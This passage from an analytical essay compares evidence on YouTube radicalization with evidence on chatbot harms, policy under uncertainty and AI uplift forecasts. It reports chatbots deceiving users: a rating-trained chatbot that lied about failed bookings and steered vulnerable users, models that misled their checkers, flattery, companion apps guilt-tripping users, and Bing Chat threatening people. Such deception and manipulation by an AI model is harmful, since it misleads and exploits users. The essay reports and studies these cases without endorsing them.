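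The researchers tried two remedies, with limited success. Mixing in ordinary safety data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when it made up three quarters of the training data, but it did improve the test scores. Having another language model remove harmful conversations before each round of training often helped, but in the booking setting the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings and began to talk people out of travelling.

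Most of this training looked only one or two replies ahead, so it didn't need the far-sighted planning that Russell's argument depends on. In the therapy-like setting, the chatbot didn't have to change anyone either. It only had to find people who already rewarded bad advice. (When the researchers tried horizons of up to ten steps, training became unstable and the behaviour got no worse.)

The experiment by Williams and colleagues is the chatbot counterpart of the simulated recommenders. It has the same weakness, because it had no real users and the researchers decided in advance what the simulated ones would reward. They argue that the result matters as long as a small minority of real people give ratings like these, which seems plausible, and a company with rating data could check it. Their experiment has one advantage over the toy recommenders, because it used a real chatbot whose earlier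 safety training should have worked against the result.

If OpenAI's diagnosis is right, the GPT-4o update later showed that ratings from real users can push a widely used chatbot toward flattery. The update isn't an example of targeting, though, since ordinary users noticed the flattery too. Williams and colleagues also cite a study by Wen and colleagues from about the same time, in which training on human ratings led models to mislead the people who checked their answers.

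Commercial products also provide evidence. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes an audit of six major companion apps, which offer chatbots as friends or partners. Five responded to a user's goodbye with emotional pressure such as guilt, and these messages made people stay longer. Like the sock-puppet studies of YouTube, the audit can show what the apps do, but not whether they learned this behavior from user data or their designers intended it.

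### More than a million people a week

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates that 0.07% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. It also estimates that 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Some people belong to more than one of these groups.

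ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time (Zeff, 2025, *OpenAI says over a million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly*). The percentages come to about 560,000 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania and 1.2 million with signs of suicidal planning.

These numbers are useful to anyone deciding how much care ChatGPT's replies need. But they don't show whether ChatGPT made anyone's condition better or worse. Take a hypothetical 100,000 users, of whom 150 are planning suicide in a given week:

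| How many of the same people would be planning suicide without ChatGPT | Effect of ChatGPT |
|---|---|
| 100 | Adds 50 |
| 150 | None |
| 200 | Prevents 50 |

OpenAI's count would be the same in every row. Comparing users with non-users wouldn't settle the matter, because people in distress may be more likely to turn to a chatbot at night when nobody else is awake. A fair comparison would also need an outcome that can be measured in both groups, such as clinical questionnaire scores or hospital admissions, because people who don't use ChatGPT have no conversations for OpenAI to flag.

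The counts themselves are also uncertain. OpenAI warns that for rare conditions, a detector may flag more healthy people than sick ones. Suppose that 0.03% of users show signs of psychosis or mania, and that the detector catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 0.05% of everyone else. It would flag 0.077% of users, close to the published figure, and about two thirds of those flags would be false alarms. OpenAI doesn't report its actual error rates.

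The time period also matters, as it did for the share of puppets that encountered a problematic channel. The total number of people who showed signs of suicidal planning over a year would be 1.2 million if they were the same people every week, and 62 million if they were different people each week. The true number must be somewhere in between, and a weekly figure can't narrow it down.

Like the browsing panels, OpenAI's logs describe a small group without showing how people came to be in it. OpenAI also announced a large improvement that it had measured itself, as YouTube did in 2019. It said that replies falling short of its standards in these areas were 65% to 80% less common after an update to GPT-5. Outside psychiatrists and psychologists compared more than 1,800 replies for the company and found 39% to 52% fewer unwanted ones from the new model than from GPT-4o, although any two experts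 agreed on a reply only 71% to 77% of the time. These results all concern ChatGPT's replies and don't measure how its users were doing later.

### Trials of chatbots and loneliness

Experiments on chatbots and loneliness came much sooner after the worry took hold than randomized experiments on YouTube's recommendations did. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues compared different ways of using ChatGPT. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues varied how strongly a chatbot encouraged people to befriend it. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), Zhao, Wang and colleagues paid people to stop using AI.

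| Trial | People | Length | Assigned at random | Main results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | 981 | Four weeks, at least 5 minutes a day | Text or voice, and type of conversation | Voice: slightly less loneliness and dependence than text. Personal topics: slightly more loneliness, less dependence than open conversation |
| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 in the UK | Four weeks, 5 to 10 minutes each weekday | How strongly the chatbot sought a relationship | More attachment, no discernible benefit to psychosocial health |
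| Zhao and colleagues | 625 in the US | Two weeks, plus a later survey | 14 days without AI, or one | Loneliness lower by 0.10 standard deviations, and by 0.16 two weeks later |

The best-known finding of Fang and colleagues, a team from MIT and OpenAI, isn't in the table. People who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended up lonelier, saw less of other people and depended more on the chatbot. But participants chose how much time to spend, so those whose month was going badly may have talked to it more. The design therefore can't establish that daily use "impacts" loneliness, in the words of the paper's heading. The slight fall in loneliness across the whole sample isn't evidence of a benefit either, because the trial had no group without a chatbot.

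Kirk and colleagues adjusted a chatbot's friendliness with a steering vector, which changes a model's internal activity directly rather than through written instructions. They could set it anywhere from −1 (cold and formal) to +1 (very warm, claiming feelings and experiences of its own). On scales from 0 to 100, people who talked to the warmer versions were 6 points sadder when conversations ended and felt 10 points better understood than people who talked to the colder ones. Attachment was highest at moderate warmth. When the researchers scored 100 commercial and open models on the same friendliness scale, the typical 2025 model scored +0.28, and newer models tended to be warmer than older ones.

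People also tired of the warmth. In the first conversation, they rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones, but by the twentieth the gap was only 4 points. A company that relied on first impressions would overestimate the lasting appeal of a warm chatbot almost threefold. This fits OpenAI's first explanation of the GPT-4o update, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

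People who used the warmer versions became more inclined to seek AI companionship, even as the appeal faded. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the early stages of dependence, in which people want something more while liking it less. The strength of that interpretation depends partly on what the chatbots are compared with. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* describes a 21-day trial in which 183 people either talked to an AI companion every day or played word games. Four weeks later, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion.

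Zhao and colleagues came closest to measuring how AI affects people who already use it, much as the deactivation experiments did for Facebook. They used a browser extension to block more than 30 AI services. Participants who gave up AI for two weeks met more people in person and felt more supported, but the researchers detected no change in their emotional state or the time they spent working.

The effect on loneliness is small, and the evidence for it isn't strong. The reported p-value of 0.028 implies a 95% range of roughly 0.01 to 0.19 standard deviations, and the researchers had planned the sample to detect effects of 0.3. A larger share of people also dropped out of the one-day group (26%) than the two-week group (14%), perhaps because the longer break paid $80 and the shorter one $5.71. If loneliness had fallen by 0.4 standard deviations more among the 82 people who left the one-day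 group than among those who stayed, the effect would disappear. An analysis that adjusted for dropouts gave a similar estimate, but it can adjust only for differences the researchers measured.

If the effect is real, it probably doesn't come from AI friendship. Productivity was the most frequent use of ChatGPT for 84% of participants. Some said that without it, they had asked relatives for recipes or talked through ideas with colleagues. Loneliness also fell more among participants with older accounts, which would make sense if the habit of asking other people fades slowly. The study provides little evidence about people who depend heavily on a chatbot for company, because it excluded anyone unwilling to give up AI for $40 a week.

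The trials made different comparisons, so their results don't contradict one another. Fang's team compared one kind of chatbot use with another, Kirk's compared warm chatbots with cold ones, and Zhao's compared two weeks without AI with almost no break from it. Like the studies of recommendations, the trials were too small to detect a severe effect on one user in 1,000, so the question most people have about OpenAI's figures on psychosis and suicide remains open.

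Surveys reach far more people but can't separate cause from effect. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) describes a Gallup study, published in November 2026, of about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. A third of them had used AI as a companion, and those who had were lonelier. Gallup's researchers said they couldn't tell whether loneliness leads people to AI, AI affects their social lives, or something else explains both.

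A correlation like this could easily arise even if AI had no effect. Suppose that 20% of young people are already lonely, and that half of them try an AI companion, compared with 29% of the rest. A third of all young people would then have used one, as Gallup found, and 30% of the users would be lonely, compared with 15% of everyone else.

Following the same people over time helps a little. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, for a year and found that sustained companionship went along with lower well-being later on. But only 439 of the 1,182 participants answered the second survey. According to *do ai companions make loneliness worse?* (Moen, 2026), a summary on an app maker's website, another study followed more than 2,000 adults for 12 months and found that chatbot use predicted later loneliness and loneliness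 predicted later use. If influence runs both ways, both directions contribute to the Gallup correlation, and a single survey can't show how much each contributes.

### A chatbot's model as the recommender

The models behind chatbots can also rank videos. In *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems* (Ghasemian, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026), some of the researchers behind the counterfactual bots reused the recommendations those bots had collected. For each of 9,848 short stretches of viewing by 97 people, they gave a language model summaries of the last ten videos and of the 30 videos YouTube had listed in the sidebar, and had it reorder the 30.

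One set of instructions told the model to rank videos only by how well they matched the person's viewing. Another also asked for a wider range of views and told the model to move conspiratorial or extreme videos down. For each list, the researchers then calculated how often a randomly chosen "problematic" video ranked above a randomly chosen other video. A result of 0.50 means the order neither favours nor disfavours problematic videos.

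| Instructions | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-5.6 Sol | Qwen3.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match the person's viewing | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| Also widen the range and demote extreme videos | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.29 |

These figures are for people who had been watching right-leaning videos, since there were too few left-leaning sessions to analyze reliably. YouTube's own order scored 0.48. When told only to match a person's viewing, two of the three models moved problematic videos up for people who had watched such videos. The second set of instructions also asked for a wider range of videos and fewer extreme ones, and with it all three models ranked problematic videos lower than YouTube had. The researchers tested those two requests together, so it isn't clear how much each contributed.

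A simpler program that only measured how similar each video's text was to the person's recent viewing scored 0.68, higher than any of the three models. So matching people closely to what they have just watched can produce the effect without a chatbot's model.

GPT-5.6 Sol's result is harder to explain. The model refused 590 of 600 requests in a related test that asked it to favour partisan videos, so its safety training may also have affected the ordinary rankings. Ghasemian and colleagues couldn't confirm this from outside the model. If this explanation is right, whether a platform promotes extreme videos could depend on which company's model it uses.

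The study covers only the order of 30 videos that YouTube had already chosen, and nobody watched the new lists. The labels are also rough, since GPT-4o-mini decided which videos were problematic and human reviewers agreed with only 62% of its flags. Still, the results are a reason not to apply the bot experiment's reassuring findings to future systems. Those findings describe YouTube's ranking in early 2023, and a platform that used a language model to rank videos instead could get a different result from the same viewers and videos.

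### Where the comparison with YouTube fails

YouTube's recommender chooses among videos that other people have made, while a chatbot writes its own replies. Munger and Phillips could argue that far-right videos spread because creators began to supply an audience that already existed. With a chatbot, no creator has to come first, so someone with a belief that nobody else holds can get a fluent defence of it within seconds. The company behind a chatbot also has more direct control. OpenAI reduced much of the flattery on a Sunday night by changing the instructions that ChatGPT receives with every conversation, whereas YouTube would have had to find and demote thousands of videos.

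Some questions are easier to answer about chatbots than about YouTube. Researchers can give two models the same prompt and compare the replies, without having to decide what a viewer would otherwise have watched. Some replies are also wrong by any standard, and researchers can establish that without a control group. For example, a chatbot misleads its user if it says it has booked a flight when the booking failed.

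Privacy makes other questions harder to answer. A YouTube video is the same for every viewer, so Ribeiro's team could label it once, and they could count the comments under it because those were public. Each conversation with a chatbot is different, and usually only the user and the company can read it. A browsing panel like Nielsen's would record that someone had opened ChatGPT, but not what it wrote. Researchers can ask people to share their conversations, as Zhao's team did, but people whose conversations are the most troubling may be less willing to share them.

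Auditing a chatbot also requires writing the user's half of the conversation, whereas Haroon's puppets only had to play videos. The chatbot's replies depend on what that user reveals. People reveal a lot, and participants in Kirk's trial rated their comfort with sharing personal information at 68 out of 100 on average. A man might tell a chatbot in one evening that he is lonely, which YouTube could only have inferred from months of his viewing. An auditor whose script leaves out the loneliness would not see the replies he gets.

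## Measuring and acting before strong evidence exists

Governments and companies have to decide what to do about chatbots while the trials are still short and small. The *International AI Safety Report*, which more than 100 independent experts advised on, calls this problem the "evidence dilemma". Its February 2026 edition says that AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly. A government that acts early may impose unnecessary rules, but if it waits for proof, it may act after the damage is done.

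YouTube changed its recommendations in January 2019, before there was strong evidence on whether they radicalized viewers. Because the old system is gone, nobody can now say whether the change came too late or was never needed.

### How much evidence to ask for

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell argue that asking for too much evidence before acting can make the evidence harder to get. (Krueger also led the simulations of hidden incentives in recommenders.) They were responding to calls for evidence-based policy from both politicians and researchers. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024, writing that regulation must rest on "empirical evidence and science". The same year, Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors wrote in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* that risks "should meet a high evidentiary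 standard" before policymakers adopt "highly committal" measures.

Casper and his colleagues think the evidence policymakers see tends to understate the risks. Companies choose what to disclose. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users, and the company patched the problem without publishing a report on its causes. Effects on society are also harder to measure than a model's answers to test questions. And an unprecedented disaster leaves no evidence until it happens. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine times before it exploded in 1986, and this record helped lead engineers to neglect the warnings. But even a shuttle with a 28% chance of exploding on each flight would survive nine flights in a row about one time in 20.

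The point about disclosure fits YouTube well, since its officials told Roose about reassuring internal tests but kept the data.

Their historical argument is weaker. They compare calls for more evidence on AI with the delaying tactics of the tobacco and fossil fuel industries, and quote a doctor who told Congress in 1965 not to act on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence". By then the US Surgeon General had already concluded that smoking causes lung cancer, so the industry was disputing strong evidence, whereas YouTube's critics in 2018 had a few anecdotes and some counts of recommendations. The alarm about tobacco and climate change also turned out to be right, while Noah Smith chooses examples where he thinks it was wrong, Dungeons & Dragons and violent video games. Adding more examples of either kind would not show how often early alarms are right.

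The most useful part of the paper is its distinction between substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, and process regulation, which limits how they go about it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, and requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone substantive regulation, but they argue that it is a reason to introduce process regulation sooner, because process regulation produces evidence. They list 15 process requirements for AI, including risk assessments by outsiders, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. Of the seven jurisdictions they compared in February 2025, only the EU required developers to monitor and report how people use their systems after release and what effects that use has.

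Bommasani's group also wanted more research. One of its milestones was to study the "marginal risk" of AI, meaning the risk it adds to that of existing technology. The same question, "compared with what", recurs in the YouTube studies. Casper and colleagues found the group's milestones "unworkably vague". Bommasani's later work is more specific. In a 2025 article in *Science*, he and his co-authors wrote that policy should follow evidence and also speed up its production. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended independent evaluations, whistleblower protections and a system for reporting harmful incidents, all of which are also on Casper's list.

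So the two camps are closer than their papers' titles suggest. Both would delay a burdensome restriction when the evidence is weak, and both want companies to disclose more in the meantime. Their remaining disagreement is partly about trust. Casper and colleagues point out that five of the 2024 article's seventeen authors, including the head of AI research at Meta, had industry ties that the article didn't disclose. That is a fair complaint, but it doesn't make the article's argument wrong.

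Arvind Narayanan, another of the seventeen, had concluded during the YouTube dispute that outsiders had no good way to measure radicalization on the platform. If he is right, only the company can produce the evidence that would justify regulating it. Requiring strong evidence without also requiring disclosure would then let the company block regulation by withholding that evidence.

Disclosure alone may not help much, though. Requiring companies to register their systems may have a "practically negligible" downside, as Casper and colleagues argue, but it can also have little benefit. YouTube's 70% figure would look good in any transparency report, but it settled very little because it had no comparison group. A useful rule would have to specify the comparison a company should make.

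### How far a null result should lower a forecast

People who forecast a harm often dismiss null results, while their opponents treat each one as a refutation. Bayes' rule gives the right size for the change. If *p* is the probability that an effect exists before the study, then after a null result it becomes

$$\frac{p\,(1 - \text{power})}{p\,(1 - \text{power}) + (1 - p)(1 - \alpha)}$$

where α is the false-positive rate, the chance that the study reports an effect when there is none. Take someone who thinks the effect is as likely as not, and a study with 80% power and a false-positive rate of 5%. If the effect exists, the study misses it 20% of the time. If it doesn't, the study correctly finds nothing 95% of the time. After a null result, the probability is

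$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.20}{0.5 \times 0.20 + 0.5 \times 0.95} \approx 17\%$$

With 10% power, the study would have missed the effect 90% of the time anyway, and the probability barely moves:

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.90}{0.5 \times 0.90 + 0.5 \times 0.95} \approx 49\%$$

| Power of the study | Probability after a null result | Probability after a positive result |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 17% | 94% |
| 50% | 34% | 91% |
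| 10% | 49% | 67% |

Weak studies are poor evidence both for and against an effect, and having several of them doesn't help much. Five independent null results at 10% power lower the probability of an effect from 50% to 43%, while two at 80% power lower it to 4%. Studies of the same platform are also seldom independent. If all of them last a few weeks and recruit people who have used the site for years, they are all likely to miss slow effects and effects on new users, so the fifth study adds less than the first.

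The 50% starting point is only an example, and the strength of the evidence doesn't depend on it. A null result divides the odds of an effect by 4.75 if the study had 80% power, but by only 1.06 if it had 10% power.

Using the formula also requires choosing a specific effect, because a study's power depends on the effect's size. Liu's experiments had an 80% chance of detecting a modest shift in the average viewer's opinion, so their null results should greatly lower belief in such a shift. They had very little power to detect a large change in one viewer in 100, so someone who believed in that before the experiments should believe in it almost as much afterward. Much of the disagreement over whether the studies have "debunked" the rabbit hole comes from people using the term for different hypotheses.

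### Cheap steps and permanent ones

A 17% chance of a serious harm may still be worth acting on. A simple rule is to act when

$$p \times H \times s > C$$

where *p* is the probability that the harm is real, *H* is its size if it is, *s* is the share of it that the measure would avert, and *C* is the cost of the measure. Imagine that a recommender, if it does radicalize people, causes harm worth 1,000 million dollars a year. The table compares two responses, with invented costs in millions of dollars a year.

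| | Demote borderline videos | Ban personalized recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | 5 | 400 |
| Share of harm averted | 20% | 80% |
| Expected benefit if *p* is 17% | 34 | 136 |
| Expected benefit if *p* is 49% | 98 | 392 |
| Probability needed to break even | 2.5% | 50% |

After either study, demotion passes easily and the ban fails. The last row is the most useful because it reduces the need for a precise probability. Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have argued that probability estimates of the risk from human-level AI mean little without past data to calibrate them. That is a reasonable objection to reporting a probability of 17%. But deciding to demote only requires judging that the probability is above 2.5%, and many people could agree on that even if they disagreed about the exact figure.

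A worse problem with the rule is that anyone can use it to justify almost anything by imagining a large enough harm, *H*. If *H* is 100 million a year instead of 1,000 million, the rule justifies the demotion only at a probability of 25% or more, and it doesn't justify the ban even if the harm is certain. If *H* is 10,000 million, a probability of 5% is enough to justify the ban. An estimate of *H* therefore needs at least as much scrutiny as the probability.

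A permanent measure should also clear a higher bar than the rule suggests. Say that the probability is 60%, so that the ban passes, and that once enacted it will stay in force for 20 years whatever anyone learns. Enacting it now is worth, in millions,

$$20 \times (0.6 \times 800 - 400) = 1{,}600$$

If a study could settle the matter within a year, the government could wait and enact the ban only if the harm proved real:

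$$0.6 \times 19 \times (800 - 400) = 4{,}560$$

Waiting is worth almost three times as much, because it avoids a 40% chance of paying for 19 or 20 years without preventing any harm. The government can demote the videos in the meantime and reverse this if the study finds no harm.

The case for waiting is weaker if the harm can't be undone or if nobody might run the study. If people keep the accounts they followed and the beliefs they formed, as the experiment on X suggests they might, a year's delay causes more than one year of harm. If nobody runs the study, a year of waiting loses the 80 million that the ban would have been worth that year and produces no evidence. Casper and colleagues are right about this, and it is why the choice of what to measure comes before most other choices.

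### Planning the measurement before the change

A demotion is easy to reverse, but a company that applies it to everyone at once permanently loses the chance to compare it with the old system over the same period. YouTube could have avoided this in 2019 by keeping a random 1% of viewers, about 20 million people, on the old recommender for a year. It could then have reported how much less borderline video everyone else watched than this group during those months, and whether the two groups' subscriptions and opinions had diverged.

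A company shouldn't leave people with a system it suspects of harming them, and a staged rollout of the new system avoids most of this problem. Everyone gets the new system within, say, six months, in random order. This measures only effects that appear within those six months, so it would miss a conversion as slow as Caleb Cain's. Even a staged withdrawal would be hard to defend for something as plainly bad as the flattering version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI withdrew within days. But OpenAI had given that version early to a randomly chosen group of users in an A/B test, and it could still study how they fared.

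A comparison group on the same site has another limit, which matters more for recommenders than for chatbots. Creators make what the majority's algorithm rewards, and the people left on the old system see those videos too. An experiment on viewers therefore can't detect the effect on supply that Munger described. Introducing the change in different countries at different times can detect it, at least for creators whose audience is mostly in one country.

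None of this tells a researcher what to look for. That has to come from the forecast, and the critics' forecast was a chain of five links. If each link has an 80% chance of holding, given the ones before it, all five hold with a probability of

$$0.8^5 \approx 33\%$$

Writing out each link in the chain makes a forecast look less certain than telling it as a story, and shows which link a given study tests. The forecast also needs to state the size of the expected effect. A critic in 2018 could have written, "Of new accounts that start with mainstream political videos, 1% will subscribe to a white nationalist channel within a year, compared with 0.3% of similar accounts that never get such videos recommended." This example is invented, but YouTube could have tested it with about 2,100 accounts in each group, and both sides would have known beforehand what result would count as a failure.

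That sentence includes a baseline, which most of the early claims about YouTube didn't. The baseline is even easier to leave vague for chatbots. A chatbot that consoles a widower at three in the morning may be worse than a good friend, about as good as a late-night radio show, and better than having no one to talk to. A company choosing between two versions of its model needs a different baseline, the older version.

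Researchers can send old and new versions of a chatbot the same prompts years later only if the old version has been kept. An archive needs the model, its settings and the hidden instructions that come with each conversation. OpenAI's first fix for the flattery showed that the instructions matter, so a copy of the model alone isn't enough. A recommender is harder to preserve because it also needs a catalogue of videos and people's viewing histories, and videos disappear from the catalogue over time. With all three parts, researchers could have tested the first link directly by running the 2017 system on viewing histories from 2017 and comparing the scores it gave to extreme and mild videos. Keeping years of people's viewing records would have been a real drawback, and is a good reason to store them under outside supervision and delete them after a fixed time.

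Choosing whom to measure matters as much as choosing when. In Chen's panel, seven people accounted for 80% of the viewing of extremist channels. A researcher recruiting at random would need about 33,000 volunteers to find 200 people like them, but a platform can find them in its logs and invite them. Researchers can still estimate averages for all users by weighting each group by its share of users divided by its share of the sample. If heavy viewers are 0.6% of users but half of the sample, each one gets a weight of 0.006/0.5 = 0.012, and each of the others gets 0.994/0.5, or about 2.

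People selected because they watched a great deal last month will, on average, watch less next month, whatever the platform recommends. If a company changes their recommendations and then measures a decline, the decline is weak evidence that the change worked. To measure the effect, the company needs a comparison group chosen at random from the same heavy users, whose recommendations it doesn't change.

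Finally, someone has to ask people what they think. YouTube could add a few questions about political violence or trust in elections to its viewer surveys. It could put them to a sample from each group in an experiment, before the experiment starts and again some months after it ends. The experiment still needs to measure what people watch. If they see more extreme videos and their opinions don't change, watching has only a weak effect on opinions. If opinions differ although both groups watched the same things, the difference is probably due to chance.

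### What European law gives researchers

Most of these measurements depend on a company's willingness to make or share them. The EU has tried to force some sharing through Article 40 of its Digital Services Act, which applies to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, including YouTube. The article's fourth paragraph lets vetted researchers request data that isn't public if they need it to study "systemic risks", such as threats to elections or mental well-being, or to check what a company is doing about them. The twelfth paragraph lets researchers at nonprofits access data that is already public on the service without being vetted (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026, *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*).

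Applicants for private data must belong to a research institution, have no commercial interests, meet strict data security standards and apply separately for each platform. The regulator in the country where the company is based, usually Ireland, makes the decision. Bruns (2026), in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*, lists these hurdles in notes on a talk by Katrin Weller, a researcher at the German institute GESIS.

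In practice, the first year was slow. One team applied for TikTok data on October 28, 2025, the day the application portal opened. Two of its members had taken part in a pilot project on this procedure. On February 19, 2026, the team learned that its application had failed on five of seven points, including proof of independence and of data security, according to the DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026). Brandstätter (2026) reported in *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* that by May, researchers had filed almost 50 requests and nobody had received any data, though a Commission official said that regulators were getting closer to granting access.

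Accounts from September conflict. Vermeulen and Lemoine wrote that AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin nonprofit, was already using vetted access to investigate Google's AI summaries. Less than two weeks later, Bruns, reporting on a talk by Weller, wrote that regulators had approved no requests. Perhaps Vermeulen and Lemoine considered the investigation under way once the researchers had applied. Even if AlgorithmWatch did have access, almost eleven months had produced very little.

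The Commission has done more to enforce the right to public data. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers. *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) examines the case. X is contesting the fine in court, and the American government has announced that it will join the challenge, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*.

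Even if approvals become routine, Article 40 will leave much of the YouTube dispute unresolved. It gives researchers access to records that a company holds. Researchers had asked the EU for historical data and the results of platforms' own A/B tests, and both would be valuable. But the article doesn't require a company to keep a comparison group or survey its users, and it can't restore a recommender from 2016. It also covers risks in the EU, while nearly all of the evidence on YouTube comes from the United States.

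ChatGPT comes under the same rules in January 2027, because the Commission designated it a very large search engine on August 31, 2026. About 159 million people in the EU use ChatGPT's search function, but most conversations don't involve a web search, and it's unclear whether the law's strictest duties cover those that don't. Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function could count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess. If regulators disagree, researchers may get data on which news sites ChatGPT cites but not on how it talks to lonely people.

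Britain gives its regulator, Ofcom, more direct powers. In October 2026, Meta, TikTok and X lost a High Court challenge to Ofcom's February demands for data, including how many users had been exposed to harmful content (The Straits Times, *Meta, TikTok, X lose legal challenge against British watchdog*, 2026). The companies' figures will fill a gap in Chaslot's 2016 counts, but only on exposure.

### Forecasts about biology and cyberattacks

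YouTube is a single case, so it cannot show that forecasts of harm from AI are usually exaggerated. Two other forecasts have been checked against data more recently.

Many experts have warned that chatbots could help untrained people make biological weapons. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested part of this claim. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to work through tasks that model producing a virus, using a harmless virus. A randomly chosen half could use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet. The other half had only the internet, so their results served as a baseline for what novices could already do without AI. The researchers also collected forecasts beforehand, which nobody had done for YouTube.

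| Share completing the core tasks | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Forecast by experts and superforecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Result | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |

The forecasters were badly wrong about how many people would finish. Their forecast of 27% would have meant about 21 finishers among the people with AI. They may have been less wrong about how much AI helps. They expected it to multiply the completion rate by 2.25, which is within the trial's 95% range of 0.24 to 2.62. That range is wide because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had 73% power to detect a tripling of the odds of finishing and 36% power to detect a doubling. Someone who thought a tripling and no effect equally likely before the trial should now give the tripling a probability of 22%. The same calculation for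 a doubling gives 40%.

Partial progress was more informative than completion. People with AI got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and 68.8% of them managed to grow cells successfully, compared with 55.3% of the others. That suggests a modest benefit that the main outcome was too rare to detect. (Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.)

Tests on a computer showed a much larger effect than the laboratory work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), AI raised novices' accuracy on biology questions from about 5% to over 17%. The reported "4.16 times more accurate" is a ratio of odds, and accuracy itself rose a little more than threefold. The difference between the computer and laboratory results resembles the one between Haroon's sock puppets and Chen's panel. Measuring what a system offers is easier than measuring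 what people manage to do with it, and usually gives more alarming results.

The trial also tested only models from the summer of 2025. Hong and colleagues warn against using its results as an estimate of the worst case, and the results are even less informative about models released since.

The forecast about cyberattacks has been more accurate. In June 2026, the intelligence agencies of the Five Eyes countries warned that AI would transform hacking within months. On November 3, Richard Horne, the head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents. Experts hadn't yet seen security flaws being exploited more often (Martin, 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later, the centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency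 seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*).

If the later report is right, the rise was already about two months old when Horne gave his warning. Anyone who took the lack of observed attacks in early November as a sign that the forecast had failed would have been proved wrong within the month. Evidence can lag even in hacking, where victims notice, software leaves traces and a government agency collects the reports. Evidence on slow changes in belief will probably lag much further behind.

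The timing also makes Horne's warning a weaker test of prediction than the June warning, because the agency may already have had early reports. The centre described "a marked rise" but published no count and no estimate of what the same attackers would have done with older tools. Part of the increase could also come from organizations looking harder for signs of AI. Still, the forecast was right about the mechanism as well as the direction. The agency had said AI would make familiar attacks faster and cheaper without creating new ones, and it found that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel".

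These cases may have turned out differently because some harms depend more on people than others. A hacker's AI tool finds an unprotected server and breaks into it with little human effort. The biology novices had to learn to handle cells, which many of them found hard with or without advice, and radicalization requires people to change their minds. If this is the reason, forecasts of harm should be lowered for each step that requires a person to learn, choose or believe something, and lowered less as AI systems take over those steps. Three cases that weren't chosen at random can't establish such a rule, but more forecasts that state the size of the expected effect could test it.

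The defenders didn't need to settle the question before acting. The centre said that ordinary good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. Such measures are cheap and have other uses, so they would have met the decision rule in June at almost any probability.
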